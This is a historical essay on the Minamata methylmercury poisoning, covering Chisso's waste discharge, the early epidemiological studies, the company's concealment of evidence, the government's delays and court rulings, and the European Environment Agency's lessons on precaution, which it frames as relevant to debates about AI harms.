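# Minamata Mercury Poisoning as a Lesson for Precaution about AI Harms

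## The poisoning at Minamata and what was known by 1957

Minamata disease is mercury poisoning of the brain and nerves. It struck people around the city of Minamata, in southern Japan, who ate fish from waters where the Chisso chemical company discharged mercury waste from 1932 to 1968. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) already draw comparisons with industrial harms of this kind. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* compares corporate AI safety research with the tobacco industry's interference in medical research, and *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* likens some AI harms to toxic substances that build up at low doses. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines whether the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify protective action before the harm is scientifically certain, requires states to act on AI or only permits it. Minamata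 is useful to that debate because the record shows, almost month by month, what officials knew while they declined to act.

About seventy years after the disease's official discovery, the Japanese state has recognised 2,284 people as patients, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Begin Minamata Disease Survey as Early as This Year* (2026). The true number is certainly higher. Yorifuji's *Lessons From an Early-stage Epidemiological Study of Minamata Disease* (2020) cites reports that several tens of thousands of residents have neurological signs related to the poisoning.

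### How the mercury reached people

Chisso made acetaldehyde, a raw material for plastics, by passing acetylene gas through sulphuric acid that contained a mercury compound. The mercury catalysed the reaction of acetylene with water to form acetaldehyde (C₂H₂ + H₂O → CH₃CHO). Ideally a catalyst is unchanged at the end of a reaction, but a little of the mercury combined with the acetylene. In a 2001 book, Hajime Nishimura, a chemical engineer, and Tatsuaki Okamoto, a former Chisso employee, proposed how this produced methylmercury. In their account, a mercury ion bonds to acetylene, the product passes through several intermediates to become a mercury acetate, and the acetate then loses carbon dioxide. This leaves methylmercury, in which a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) is bonded directly to mercury.

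The chemists Vogt and Nieuwland had shown in 1921 that making acetaldehyde this way produces organic mercury, according to *Minamata disease*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter by Takashi Yorifuji, Toshihide Tsuda and Masazumi Harada. A Chisso researcher demonstrated it again in 1951. That year the company replaced manganese with iron as the oxidiser, and Nishimura and Okamoto estimate that its methylmercury waste then grew more than eightfold by 1959. The factory's location by the sea made the problem worse because its water was high in chloride, which turned the by-product into methylmercuric chloride. This volatile compound evaporated when the plant distilled the acetaldehyde and ran out with the waste water.

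The drain led into Minamata Bay, where fish and shellfish took up methylmercury from the water and from the smaller creatures they ate. Because methylmercury binds to protein and leaves the body slowly, it reached far higher concentrations in their flesh than in the sea. In people who ate the catch every day, it crossed from the blood into the brain and destroyed nerve cells, causing permanent damage. Patients lost feeling in their hands and feet, walked unsteadily, slurred their words, and lost some of their hearing and peripheral vision. The worst affected had convulsions, fell into a coma and died. The poison also reached children in the womb, but doctors did not accept this until 1962.

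The factory made 9,159 tonnes of acetaldehyde in 1940, did not match that again until 1955, and made 45,200 tonnes in 1960, about 40 per cent of Japan's total. The European Environment Agency estimates that 488 tonnes of mercury went into the sea from 1932 to 1968, a figure taken from a history by the broadcaster Nobuo Miyazawa. Other published estimates are several times lower. The 488 tonnes includes mercury in every form, and Nishimura and Okamoto estimate that only hundreds of kilograms of it were methylmercury.

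### A company town

Minamata had grown around the plant, from 20,000 people in 1921 to 50,000 in 1956. In 1960 Chisso employed at least 3,811 of the city's 19,819 workers. It paid half of the local taxes and ran a hospital. Ui (1992), in *Minamata Disease*, puts the share of taxes at 60 per cent in the company's best years, counting related sources of income, and adds that most city councillors had some tie to the factory. The mayor from 1950 to 1958 was Hikoshichi Hashimoto, who had developed the acetaldehyde process and managed the factory during the war. The company also mattered to the national government. Japan was running a trade deficit, plastics were an important export, and by 1959 Chisso made 85 per cent of the country's octanol, a plastics ingredient that Japan had previously had to import.

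The fishing families had far less influence. They lived in poor hamlets along the shore, ate what they caught, and were the first to notice that something was wrong.

### Warnings before May 1956

Fishermen's complaints go back to the 1920s. The former newspaper editor Takamine (2022) recounts in *A Social History of Minamata Disease* that the fishing cooperative accepted 1,500 yen from Chisso in 1926 for damage to the fishery, on condition that it never complain again. A second settlement followed in 1943, and talks in 1949 ended without agreement. Fishermen told the company that barnacles would not grow on boats moored near its outfall and that fish could not live in the water there. The company replied that these observations were "not scientific, not supported by data".

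The fishing cooperative had data on its members' catch, which fell by almost four fifths, from an average of 459,225 kg a year from 1950 to 1953 to 172,305 kg in 1955 and 95,599 kg in 1956. Members also saw fish thrashing about at the surface and seabirds that could no longer fly. On their own, these were signs of a ruined fishery, which many kinds of factory waste might have caused. The catch figures did not point to mercury or to a danger for people.

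In 1952, at the fishermen's request, the government of Kumamoto Prefecture asked the factory about its discharge. The factory mentioned in its written answer that it used mercury in the process that led to acetic acid, a product made from acetaldehyde. Five months later, Reiji Miyoshi of the prefecture's Fisheries Division inspected the plant and recommended analyzing the waste water "if it becomes necessary". The prefecture never did the analysis, and no one who later searched for the cause of the poisoning used the factory's answer.

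From about 1953 the cats of the fishing hamlets began to drool, stagger, run in circles and die in convulsions. On 1 August 1954 a local newspaper ran a story about mice overrunning Modo, a village of some 120 households that had lost all of its roughly 100 cats. Families had brought in cats from elsewhere, and those died too. The article also mentioned that Modo had no rice paddies, so pesticides were an unlikely cause. Takamine points out that a reader can now infer from the article that the trouble lay in the place rather than in the animals, and that the animals ate fish, though he grants that this is hindsight.

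On 21 April 1956 Kaneki Noda, a paediatrician at Chisso's hospital, examined a five-year-old girl who could barely walk or speak and seemed drunk. Her two-year-old sister fell ill two days later. Noda learned that others in the neighbourhood had the same symptoms, and on 1 May the hospital reported an outbreak of an unknown disease to the Minamata Public Health Centre. Japan dates the official discovery of Minamata disease from that report.

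### Two studies that pointed to the fish

Doctors first suspected an infection. They moved the patients to an isolation ward, and officials sprayed the families' homes with disinfectant. In August the School of Medicine at Kumamoto University set up a research group, and from September Shoji Kitamura, its professor of public health, led a team through the affected hamlets. *A Central Nervous System Disease of Unknown Cause* (Kitamura, Miyata and colleagues, 2020) is the English translation of their results, which came out in Japanese in January 1957, eight months after the disease was first reported.

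The team counted 52 cases since the end of 1953. Seventeen of the patients had died and only three had gone back to work. To find out what the patients had in common, the team interviewed 40 households with a patient and 68 neighbouring households without one, and compared their water, food, work and animals.

The pattern of cases did not look like an infection. When the team numbered the cases on a map in order of onset, the cases did not spread outward from any starting point, and two cases in one family could begin six days or more than a year apart. Drinking water was also an unlikely cause, since families with and without patients shared the same wells. The same was true of homegrown wheat and sweet potatoes, which both groups were about equally likely to grow.

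Fishing, however, was far more common in the affected households. Someone fished in 36 of the 40, compared with 20 of the 68 others. Yorifuji, who also co-wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter, used these counts to calculate an odds ratio, which divides the odds of fishing in the affected households by the odds in the rest: (36/4) ÷ (20/48) = 21.6. Eating fish from the bay almost every day, reported for 25 affected households and 4 of the others, has an odds ratio of 26.7. The uncertainty is large because there were so few households (the 95 per cent confidence intervals are 6.8 to 68.7 and 8.1 to 88.2), but even the lower bounds indicate a very strong association.

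Yorifuji sees no confounding factor, meaning nothing else associated with both eating fish and illness that could have produced the link. That seems slightly too strong, because the affected households were also poorer and more crowded. But poverty would not explain why 50 of 61 cats had died in the affected homes, compared with 24 of 60 in the others. Nor would it explain why similar fishing villages on either side along the coast, whose boats worked other waters, had no cases. The victims had not eaten one particular species, or only raw fish, which was evidence against a natural toxin or a parasite. Kitamura's team concluded that people fell ill after long exposure to a common cause, most likely contaminated fish and shellfish from the bay.

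The team was more careful about what had contaminated the fish. It listed Chisso's factory first among the possible sources, followed by a slaughterhouse, some undersea springs and a former navy ammunition depot. It had found no recent change in the springs, and it reported that the ammunition had left by ship and had not gone into the bay. Its data on the factory's waste water came from the factory's own engineers, whose analysis gave values for copper, lead, arsenic and manganese but not for mercury. The team could not explain why the contamination would have begun around the end of 1953. It also wrongly reported that there were no cases among infants.

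The university's research group as a whole went further on 3 November 1956, when it reported that the disease was food poisoning by a heavy metal in fish from Minamata Bay, and that it considered the factory's effluent the cause of the contamination. In February 1957 it recommended that the authorities prohibit fishing or apply the Food Sanitation Act, which allowed them to ban the sale of food that caused poisoning.

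By then the national Ministry of Health and Welfare had a team in Minamata. Its study, finished in March 1957, found the same link with fishing and also found that the disease had hit families harder near the harbour where the effluent came out than further away. The ministry's researchers, too, blamed contaminated fish, and they called for a full investigation of the factory and its waste. Later that year Hasuo Ito, the director of the Public Health Centre, fed fish and shellfish from the bay to cats, and the first cat fell ill after a week.

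By the summer of 1957, the authorities knew how the poison was reaching people, but not for certain where it came from or what it was. Two independent studies and an animal experiment agreed that the fish carried it. Chisso's factory was the chief suspect because it was nearby and there was no better candidate, but nobody had proved it was the source. Researchers had little more than a suspicion that the causative agent was a heavy metal. They investigated manganese, thallium and selenium before settling on organic mercury in July 1959, and one of them did not extract methylmercury from the acetaldehyde plant's sludge until 1962.

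These gaps mattered more for stopping the discharge than for banning sales of the fish. Officials needed good evidence of the poison's source to order a stop to the discharge. To justify a ban, they needed to know only that people were being poisoned by eating the fish, because avoiding the fish would protect families even if no one had identified the poison.

### The reply of 11 September 1957

Kumamoto Prefecture considered such a ban in March 1957. Shizuoka Prefecture had set a precedent in 1950, when it used the Food Sanitation Act against an outbreak of shellfish poisoning, also without knowing the causative agent. Kumamoto had the power to decide for itself, as Shizuoka had, but on 16 August it asked the Ministry of Health and Welfare for an opinion.

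Masayoshi Yamaguchi, chief of the ministry's Public Health Bureau, answered on 11 September. He recommended that the prefecture keep warning people not to eat fish and shellfish from a specified area of the bay, because doing so might cause the unknown disease. He also wrote that it was impossible to apply the Act to fish and shellfish from that area, because there was "no clear evidence that all fish and all shellfish are poisoned" there.

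It is hard to see why, if the fish were dangerous enough for an official warning, a ban had to wait until every one was proved toxic. Taken literally, as Takamine remarks, that standard would have required officials to catch each fish in the bay and feed it to a cat. Anyone who defied a ban on sales risked criminal punishment, whereas a warning left the decision to families who had little else to eat or sell, and they went on eating the fish. Why the ministry asked for so much proof is still disputed.

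In September 1958 Chisso moved the acetaldehyde plant's outfall to the mouth of the Minamata River, which spread the poisoning along the coast of the Shiranui Sea. At the end of 1959 it installed treatment equipment that, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, was never designed to remove mercury. In 1965 a second outbreak was discovered in Niigata, on the other side of the country, where Showa Denko made acetaldehyde by the same process. Chisso stopped making acetaldehyde in May 1968, when it no longer needed the process, and on 26 September the government accepted that the factory's waste water had caused the disease.

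## Three explanations of the delay until 1968

Chisso went on discharging methylmercury for almost eleven years after the health ministry refused to allow a ban on the fish. Some writers attribute the delay to the difficulty of the science. Others blame the company for hiding evidence and encouraging doubt, or the government for putting chemical production ahead of health. The explanations overlap, but they call for different remedies. Japan needed more research if scientists knew too little, disclosure laws if Chisso hid the facts, and a duty on officials to act if they already knew enough.

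### The science was hard

Researchers took three years to identify mercury as the poison and six to find methylmercury in the plant's sludge. *Adverse Effects of Methylmercury* (Grandjean, Satoh and colleagues, 2010) gives several reasons why this took so long. Symptoms appeared weeks or months after exposure, and it was hard to tell which mercury compound a sample contained. Methylmercury also seemed an unlikely cause because people knew it as an expensive fungicide for seed grain. According to the European Environment Agency's chapter, Kitamura later regretted that his group had ruled out mercury on the assumption that nobody would throw anything so costly into the sea.

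Grandjean and colleagues think the embarrassment of withdrawing earlier theories, such as manganese, probably added to the inertia. A good clue was neglected for a related reason. In March 1958 the British neurologist Douglas McAlpine examined 15 patients and noticed that their narrowed vision, poor hearing and unsteadiness closely resembled a 1940 description of methylmercury poisoning. He listed methylmercury as a possible cause in the *Lancet* that September. But a Kumamoto professor stopped him from telling a Japanese neurology conference, saying that too many theories would be confusing.

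Doctors also defined the disease too narrowly. They looked for the full set of symptoms in the 1940 description and so missed people with milder damage. A Kumamoto University survey of 1,152 residents of the affected areas in the early 1960s found 131 with similar neurological signs, but the official screening council recognised only two of them as patients. In March 1962 the researchers wrote that the disease "seems to have terminated at last", although the factory was still discharging methylmercury.

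All this explains why scientists were slow, but Tsuda, Yorifuji and Harada (2011), in *Environmental Health Research Implications of Methylmercury*, object that it does not explain why the authorities waited for them. They argue that preventing a disease requires knowing its source and how people are exposed to it, but not the specific substance that causes it. Researchers had traced the disease to seafood in 1956, three years before they identified mercury as the cause. Grandjean, Satoh and colleagues (2011), in *Methylmercury*, replied briefly that this letter was a useful complement to their history but did not affect their conclusions about research.

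The two sides were largely answering different questions. Grandjean and colleagues asked what had gone wrong in the research, and they too had written that uncertainty served as "an excuse for deferring corrective action". Tsuda and colleagues have the better argument about the fish, if the law allowed a ban before the agent was known.

Harada had once denied this himself. His book *Minamata Disease*, which Grandjean and colleagues cited, states that there was "no legal basis for a ban on fishing" under the Food Sanitation Act while the causative agent was unknown. The letter he signed in 2011 disputes that passage and maintains that Japanese authorities routinely applied the Act once they knew which food or facility was responsible.

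The wording of the Act partly supports the ministry. Toda (2006), in *The Food Sanitation Law and the Constitution in the Minamata Disease Case*, points out that in 1957 it covered food that contained a toxic substance, but not food merely suspected of containing one, which Parliament added only in 1972. For germs, suspicion had been enough since 1947. But officials had not always applied the Act so literally. Kumamoto Prefecture itself had applied the same article in 1956 to several outbreaks with an unknown agent. In 1955 authorities dealt with arsenic in Morinaga milk without showing that all of the milk was poisoned. And in May 1950 the health ministry had issued an instruction that was nearly the opposite of its 1957 answer to Kumamoto. It said that where the extent of a danger was unclear, restrictions should cover everything that might be dangerous and then be narrowed as investigators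 learned more.

Shizuoka Prefecture's case is the nearest comparison. In the 1940s many people died after eating clams from Lake Hamana. The prefecture invoked the Act without testing every clam, in 1949 according to Toda or 1950 according to the European Environment Agency, and new cases stopped. But residents had gathered the clams for themselves, so Toda infers that the prefecture had no fishermen to compensate. Kumamoto would have had to pay fishermen for their lost catch if it had prohibited fishing. The broadcaster Miyazawa suspects that Kumamoto was also worried about the claims that Chisso would face.

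Miyazawa's research, which Toda follows, also shows that Kumamoto came close to a ban. On 24 July 1957 the prefecture's committee on the disease decided to apply the Act, and a senior health ministry official had agreed. The vice-governor then insisted on a formal inquiry to the ministry, which led to the refusal in September.

A ban would still have had limits, because the fishing families ate their own catch. The Act regulated sales, and the Osaka District Court later held that it did not cover fish people caught for themselves. Yet even the prefecture's warnings seem to have helped. By December 1956, the prefecture had asked residents not to eat the fish and fishermen to hold back from fishing. The Supreme Court of Japan found that no new cases appeared after that month until August 1958. Toda thinks people ate less fish but never stopped. If so, eating less gave them some protection even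 though nobody yet knew what the poison was. The lull also made the problem look smaller than it was.

More research might have revealed methylmercury sooner, but it probably would not have ended the delay. The discharge continued for nearly nine years after the university group named mercury, and for about six years after one of its members found methylmercury in the sludge. An authority that waited for every scientific question to be settled might never act, because even the identity of the compound can be disputed again. In 2020 James and colleagues proposed that a different mercury compound had caused the disease, after they failed to find methylmercury in tissue from a cat that died in 1959. *Health Effects of Methylmercury in Coastal Areas of the Yatsushiro Sea* rejects the idea because it rests on one cat, and because researchers have found methylmercury in the factory, the fish and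 the patients.

### Chisso hid evidence and encouraged doubt

Chisso caused some of the scientific difficulty. The university researchers did not know what went on inside the plant. When they asked in 1957, Chisso mentioned only one organic synthetic product, vinyl chloride. Its manufacture also used a mercury catalyst, and output had grown in step with the number of patients, so the researchers concentrated on the wrong process.

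In July 1958 the Ministry of Health and Welfare told other ministries and local governments that waste from the factory had presumably poisoned the fish. Two months later Chisso moved its outfall to the river mouth without telling residents. Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company's hospital, had objected that if people near the river fell ill, it would prove that the discharge was the cause. The move in effect tested the theory on the people of the Shiranui coast, and from March 1959 doctors confirmed cases among people who ate fish caught outside the bay, as Hosokawa had feared.

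Hosokawa was also running his own experiment, feeding cats food mixed with waste water from the acetaldehyde plant. On 7 October 1959, after 78 days, cat 400 showed the symptoms of Minamata disease. Chisso kept the result secret and stopped the work. Chisso let him resume in 1960, and more cats fell ill, but he resigned in 1962 without publishing anything. Later that year Jun Ui, then a graduate student, and the photographer Shisei Kuwabara found a note of the results while visiting a doctor at the factory. Kuwabara photographed it when the doctor left the room. A magazine published the details in 1965, and in 1970 Hosokawa, dying of lung cancer, testified about the results from his hospital bed.

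The cat 400 experiment showed that waste from one particular process could produce the disease, and the authorities lacked exactly this evidence of the source. One sick cat could not identify the poison, however, so the European Environment Agency's chapter goes too far in treating the result as clear proof that the waste contained organic mercury. If Chisso thought a single animal was weak evidence, it could have allowed Hosokawa to repeat the test at once.

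Chisso stressed that its new treatment plant would purify the waste water, and most residents believed that the danger would soon be over, but mercury levels in the bay's fish did not fall. According to Miyazawa, the company deceived the university's researchers with a fake sample. The Supreme Court later found that anyone with a little knowledge of chemistry could have seen from the design drawings that the equipment was not meant to remove mercury.

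Chisso did have some serious arguments. In September 1959 it objected that no similar disease had appeared near other factories that used the same process. Nobody could explain how the inorganic mercury Chisso used became organic. It was also odd that cases had risen abruptly from 1954, even though the plant had made acetaldehyde since 1932.

These points had answers, though the university could not fully give them at the time. Chisso was by far the largest acetaldehyde producer, it made more methylmercury per tonne than other plants, and its salty water made it easier for the compound to escape. The change of oxidiser in 1951 and the growth in output explain much of the later rise in cases. On the chemistry, one of Chisso's own researchers had shown in 1951 that the process produced organic mercury. The argument from other factories was refuted in January 1965 by the Niigata outbreak, which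 occurred near the plant of the second-largest producer and affected more than 1,500 people.

Chisso raised a fourth, much weaker objection, that the university group had suspected other metals before mercury. The group had dropped those metals because they did not produce the same effects in cats, which is how such research should work.

Others proposed alternative causes. Takeji Ohshima, executive director of the Japanese Association of Chemical Industries, blamed explosives that the military had supposedly dumped in the bay, although Kitamura's team had already reported that the ammunition had left by ship. In April 1960 Raisaku Kiyoura of the Tokyo Institute of Technology proposed amines, a group of nitrogen compounds, and newspapers took up the idea enthusiastically. The next year Kikuji Tokita of Toho University suggested that the amines came from rotten fish, although anyone who visited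 the hamlets could see that the families ate fresh fish. Tokita thanked Chisso, Ohshima and Kiyoura in his paper.

That April, leading professors from Tokyo formed the Tamiya Committee, named after its chairman, the president of the Japanese Medical Association. Chisso was its main sponsor, and its members disputed the organic mercury theory. The dean of Kumamoto's medical school refused to take part. His successor joined in 1961 and accepted money from the committee and Chisso. In 1963, when a newspaper reported that Katsuro Irukayama had found methylmercury in the factory's sludge, the new dean reprimanded him and telephoned Chisso to apologise.

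These professors may have believed their own theories despite the funding. But Chisso had the result from cat 400 by then, so its role looks like manufactured doubt, meaning uncertainty that an interested party creates or exaggerates to delay action. The rival theories were also a poor reason to leave the fish on sale, because everyone agreed that eating fish was poisoning people, whether the cause was explosives, amines or mercury.

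How much Chisso knew before October 1959 is less certain. The European Environment Agency's summary states flatly that the company knew it was discharging methylmercury, but according to the chapter itself, the researcher's 1951 finding does not show whether the company understood the danger. European doctors had reported workplace poisoning by organic mercury in the 1930s, and in 1987 a court examined whether Chisso knew of one such study but reached no firm conclusion.

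Forced disclosure would have helped. A full account of the plant's processes in 1957 would have pointed researchers towards acetaldehyde, and publishing Hosokawa's result would have made the source very hard to deny. But the prefecture had held the factory's written statement about mercury since 1952 and had not used it. The authorities also did not act when a small local paper, the *Minamata Times*, reported on 10 December 1959 that the acetaldehyde process used mercury and suggested a link with the disease.

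### The state protected production

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from a book by Michio Hashimoto, a former head of the health ministry's pollution section. According to the book, officials at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry sent weekly demands in the late 1950s that the agency responsible for water quality never ban the discharge of waste water. They argued that Japan's economy could not grow if an industry as large as Chisso stopped.

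Court findings support this account. Around September 1958, soon after the health ministry had implicated the factory, a trade ministry bureau chief asked the health ministry not to make definite statements while the cause was unsettled. On 11 November 1959 a trade ministry representative presented Chisso's two main arguments to a meeting of researchers and officials, and concluded that the ministry could not accept the factory's waste water as the cause.

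The next day an expert committee advised the health minister that an organic mercury compound was the main cause of the disease, but did not mention Chisso. A health ministry section chief had told the committee's representative beforehand not to blame the factory, because its responsibility was not "scientifically" proved. The committee dissolved after giving its advice. The European Environment Agency's chapter calls the dissolution sudden and unexplained, but the Supreme Court found that the committee dissolved because its report had completed its task.

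The court's version is plausible, but the government's later research did not build on the report. The Economic Planning Agency took over the research and shared it with the trade ministry and others, and a new council spent much of its time on possible objections to the organic mercury theory. *An Examination of "Minamata Disease General Investigation and Research Liaison Council"* (2010) describes this as a process of making the theory uncertain. The council last met in March 1961, and no government agency studied the disease from March 1962 until 1968.

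The trade ministry did intervene in August 1959, when it told Chisso to close the river outfall, speed up work on the treatment plant and cooperate with investigators. Chisso had the equipment in place by December, so the ministry could evidently get results when it wanted them. But it then left the acetaldehyde process alone, even though its own laboratory's tests, which ran until August 1960, found 0.002 to 0.084 parts per million of mercury in the factory's waste water.

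In 1960 Kumamoto Prefecture tested the hair of 1,645 healthy fishermen around the Shiranui Sea for mercury. The median level was 30 parts per million in Minamata and 21.5 in Goshonoura, on the far side of the sea, compared with 2.1 in the city of Kumamoto. The investigators asked for further studies because the source of the mercury was still there. The prefecture ended the work in 1962 and never told the fishermen their results.

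A lawyer later asked an official behind the 1957 refusal why he had gone beyond the law to import polio vaccine from Russia, yet had not used the law at Minamata. He replied that "Chisso never existed behind the polio outbreak". This remark and Hashimoto's account of the weekly demands are recollections from long afterwards, so the timing of the government's decisions is stronger evidence. Chisso ended acetaldehyde production in May 1968, and the government accepted the cause of the disease four months later. By then, according to Toda, no plant in Japan still used the mercury process. The government designated the waters around Minamata for pollution control in 1969, after the methylmercury discharge had ended.

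Pressure from Niigata, where a lawsuit began in 1967, may also have influenced the timing. The official statement of September 1968 credited the end of the disease partly to a 1957 ban on eating the bay's fish, although there had been no such ban. Miyazawa reads the mistake as a sign that officials by then assumed there must have been one.

### What the courts decided

In March 1973 the Kumamoto District Court ordered Chisso to compensate the patients who had sued it. The court also struck down the "sympathy money" agreements of December 1959, in which patients had accepted small payments and given up further claims even if Chisso's waste later proved to be the cause of their illness. In 1979 the same court convicted the company's former president and former factory head, and gave them suspended two-year sentences. The convictions became final in 1988.

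The state's liability took much longer to establish. The Supreme Court first ruled on the government's responsibility on 15 October 2004, according to The Japan Times' *Top court holds state to account for Minamata* (2004). The plaintiffs had moved from the Minamata area to western Honshu and refused the settlement that ended the other suits. The court held that the state had acted illegally from January 1960 by failing to regulate the factory's waste water.

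The court reasoned that by the end of November 1959 the state knew of many patients and deaths, could have known with high probability that the cause was an organic mercury compound from the acetaldehyde plant, and could measure mercury in the waste water. Two water-quality laws, in force since March 1959, allowed the state to designate polluted waters, set limits for them, and order a factory to improve its treatment or suspend a process. The trade minister could have issued such an order by the end of December. The court found the failure to do so "remarkably lacking in rationality" (Kamata 2004, English version, *A Minamata Verdict and an Administrative Travesty*). It rejected the claims of eight patients who had moved away before 1960. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the high court decision that the court upheld made the state and the prefecture liable, together with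 Chisso, for up to a quarter of the damages.

The date partly reflects when the two water laws were passed. They did not exist in 1957, so the state could not have used them then, whatever it knew. But Kumamoto Prefecture already had a relevant power, because a 1951 fisheries regulation let the governor order a polluter to install equipment to prevent harm to marine life. The court held that the governor should have used this power by the end of December 1959, and no earlier. So the date probably also reflects how strong the evidence against the factory had become.

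The plaintiffs lost their argument that the authorities should have applied the Food Sanitation Act to the fish by 1957. The Supreme Court upheld the high court on this point in a few lines that never mention the Act. Earlier, the Kumamoto District Court had held in 1987 that the authorities should have applied the Act in 1957, but the Tokyo District Court had fully accepted the ministry's reasoning in 1992.

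The Supreme Court's test for liability was whether inaction had been markedly unreasonable, so a bad decision could still pass it. Hashimoto and colleagues, whom Toda quotes, concluded that the authorities should have prohibited fishing as soon as they knew the bay's fish were causing the disease, without weighing the cost of compensation against people's health.

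## What the European Environment Agency concluded, and the objections

Hashimoto and colleagues judged officials who already knew what was making people ill. The European Environment Agency, which supplies the European Union with environmental information, also wanted lessons for officials who know less. It published two volumes of case studies, both titled *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, about hazards that governments were slow to control.

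The first volume, from 2001, has 14 case studies, including asbestos, the ozone layer and mad cow disease, but not Minamata. The editors' closing analysis, the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, does not mention Minamata either, but it supplies most of the ideas that the agency later applied to Minamata. The second volume, from 2013, contains the Minamata chapter by Yorifuji, Tsuda and Harada. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013), the agency also wanted to cover false alarms, which the first volume lacked, and newer technologies such as nanotechnology, genetically modified crops and mobile phones.

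### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The 2001 editors thought the word "uncertainty" covered too much. They use "risk" when people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, "uncertainty" when people know the outcomes but have no good basis for the probabilities, and "ignorance" when some of the outcomes have not occurred to anyone. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* classes asbestos as a risk from about 1965, because doctors knew by then which diseases it caused. It classes antibiotics in animal feed as an uncertainty from 1969, when scientists knew that resistance might spread to people but not how likely this was. Its example of ignorance is the damage to the ozone layer from gases in refrigerators and spray cans, which nobody had imagined before 1974.

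The clearest case of ignorance at Minamata was poisoning in the womb. Doctors in the 1950s believed that the placenta protected the foetus from poisons. The European Environment Agency's chapter reprints Harada's account of meeting two brothers with identical symptoms in 1961. Their mother told him that, according to the doctors, the nine-year-old had Minamata disease but the five-year-old had cerebral palsy, because he had been ill from birth and had never eaten fish. She disagreed. She had eaten the same fish as her husband and older son while she was pregnant, and she thought she had few symptoms because the baby had absorbed the mercury. Harada dismissed this as an amateur's fancy.

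He later found that she was right. Of 188 children born from 1955 to 1958 in the three most contaminated areas, 13 had severe symptoms resembling cerebral palsy. That is 6.9 per cent, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 per cent in Japan as a whole, which would have meant about one case or none. Yet mothers who asked for help with medical costs were told they would get it only after some of the children had died and autopsies had confirmed the illness. Two autopsies did so, and 17 patients were officially diagnosed in December 1962. Harada eventually identified 66 cases, including 13 deaths. He also collected umbilical cords, which Japanese families traditionally keep, and found that the methylmercury levels in them rose and fell with Chisso's acetaldehyde output.

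The ignorance ended in 1959, when Kitamura suggested that the poison might reach infants through the placenta or their mothers' milk. From then until 1962, the authorities faced an uncertainty and chose to wait for proof. In 1957, officials who tried to estimate the harm from the fish would almost certainly have left out unborn children, but a ban would still have protected some of them. The best reason the case offers for taking ignorance seriously is that the harm officials know about may be only part of the total. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, which closes the 2013 volume, describes a similar pattern with asbestos. Doctors identified asbestosis early in the twentieth century, then linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to the cancer mesothelioma around 1960.

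Precautions can also have unknown harmful effects. The 2001 editors mention MTBE, a petrol additive that seemed a simple way to replace lead but persisted in groundwater and spoiled its taste. They admit that it may seem impossible to prepare for outcomes nobody has thought of, but suggest watching for general warning signs, such as whether a substance is new, lasts a long time or builds up in living things. Methylmercury would have failed such a test, but only if regulators had known it was in the waste. The editors call it "institutional ignorance" when someone in society has the relevant information but the decision-makers do not. This happened at Minamata, where Chisso's own researcher had found the organic mercury in 1951.

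### How much proof to require

The European Environment Agency lists several levels of proof, from a scientific suspicion of risk, through reasonable grounds for concern and the balance of evidence, to proof beyond reasonable doubt. A law can use more than one level. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law let regulators act on a suspicion of harm but expected manufacturers to show safety beyond reasonable doubt. The agency treats the choice of level as political and says it should depend on the size of the possible harm, the benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. Its twelfth lesson is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting on reasonable grounds for concern.

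The choice of level of proof shifts the date for acting on the factory's discharge by several years. There were reasonable grounds for concern by November 1956, when the university group named the effluent as the likely source. The balance of evidence pointed to Chisso by July 1958 at the latest, when the health ministry itself presumed as much. Proof beyond reasonable doubt arguably came only in 1962, with the discovery of methylmercury in the plant's sludge. The choice matters little for the fish, because the ministry's 1957 demand for proof about every fish was stricter than any standard on the agency's list, including that of a criminal court.

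More research can make the cause of an illness harder to identify. The 2001 editors point out that when scientists start from a substance and look for its effects, a wider search reveals more dangers, but when they start from an illness and look for its cause, a wider search can turn up more possible causes and so weaken the case for each one. The search at Minamata began with an illness, and investigators considered several other metals before mercury.

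Several other lessons fit the case. One is to use the knowledge of local people, such as the fishermen and the mother whom Harada met. The editors add that this knowledge needs as much scrutiny as expert opinion, because asbestos workers used to cite the healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party as evidence that asbestos was harmless. Another lesson is to keep regulators independent of the interests they regulate, and the trade ministry was not independent. The editors also want to lower the barriers between disciplines. According to the European Environment Agency's chapter, doctors in Kumamoto kept looking for the causative agent and never reported the outbreak as food poisoning, although the Food Sanitation Act required them to. The chapter suggests that such reports would have made it hard for the government to avoid applying the Act.

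Comparing the cost of a precaution with the damage it prevents can help to set the level of proof required. If the precaution costs C, the damage is D and the probability that the danger is real is p, then acting pays on average when p × D > C, or p > C/D. Japan's Environment Ministry's *Minamata Disease The History and Measures* reproduces 1991 estimates for the area around Minamata Bay. Pollution control cost Chisso an average of 123 million yen a year. The damage came to 12,631 million yen a year, including 7,671 million in compensation to patients, 4,271 million for dredging the bay and 689 million for the fishery. On these figures, controlling the waste was worthwhile if the probability that it was dangerous was above 123/12,631, or about 1 per cent.

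That threshold is probably too low for a decision made in 1957. The prevention figure is what Chisso spent on pollution control, which may be much less than the cost of stopping the process or redesigning it at short notice. Some of the damage had also already happened. But even if prevention had cost ten times as much and avoided only half the damage, the threshold would be about 19 per cent, and by the summer of 1957 the probability that the factory was to blame was surely higher than that.

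The damage figure also leaves out suffering and anyone whom Chisso did not compensate. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* warns that estimates of the cost of inaction have often been far too low, partly because it is clear what prevention costs and who pays for it, while the damage is spread over many people and years. At Minamata, Chisso would have paid for prevention, but the fishing families bore most of the harm, so a precaution that was cheap for Japan could still look expensive to the company.

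### Who counts as a patient

Japan has never settled how many people the poisoning harmed. Under the "sympathy money" agreements of 1959, Chisso paid 300,000 yen for each death and 100,000 yen a year to each affected adult. By 1969 only 89 people had qualified, not counting those poisoned in the womb.

In August 1971 Japan's Environment Agency relaxed the test. If mercury in fish had clearly affected a patient, doctors were to presume that their neurological signs came from Minamata disease, even when other causes were conceivable. The European Environment Agency's chapter calls this an early use of the precautionary principle. That is a loose use of the term, because the harm had already happened, but the problem of proof is similar. Under a strict test, some people whom Chisso poisoned are denied compensation, but relaxing it means compensating some people who are ill for other reasons.

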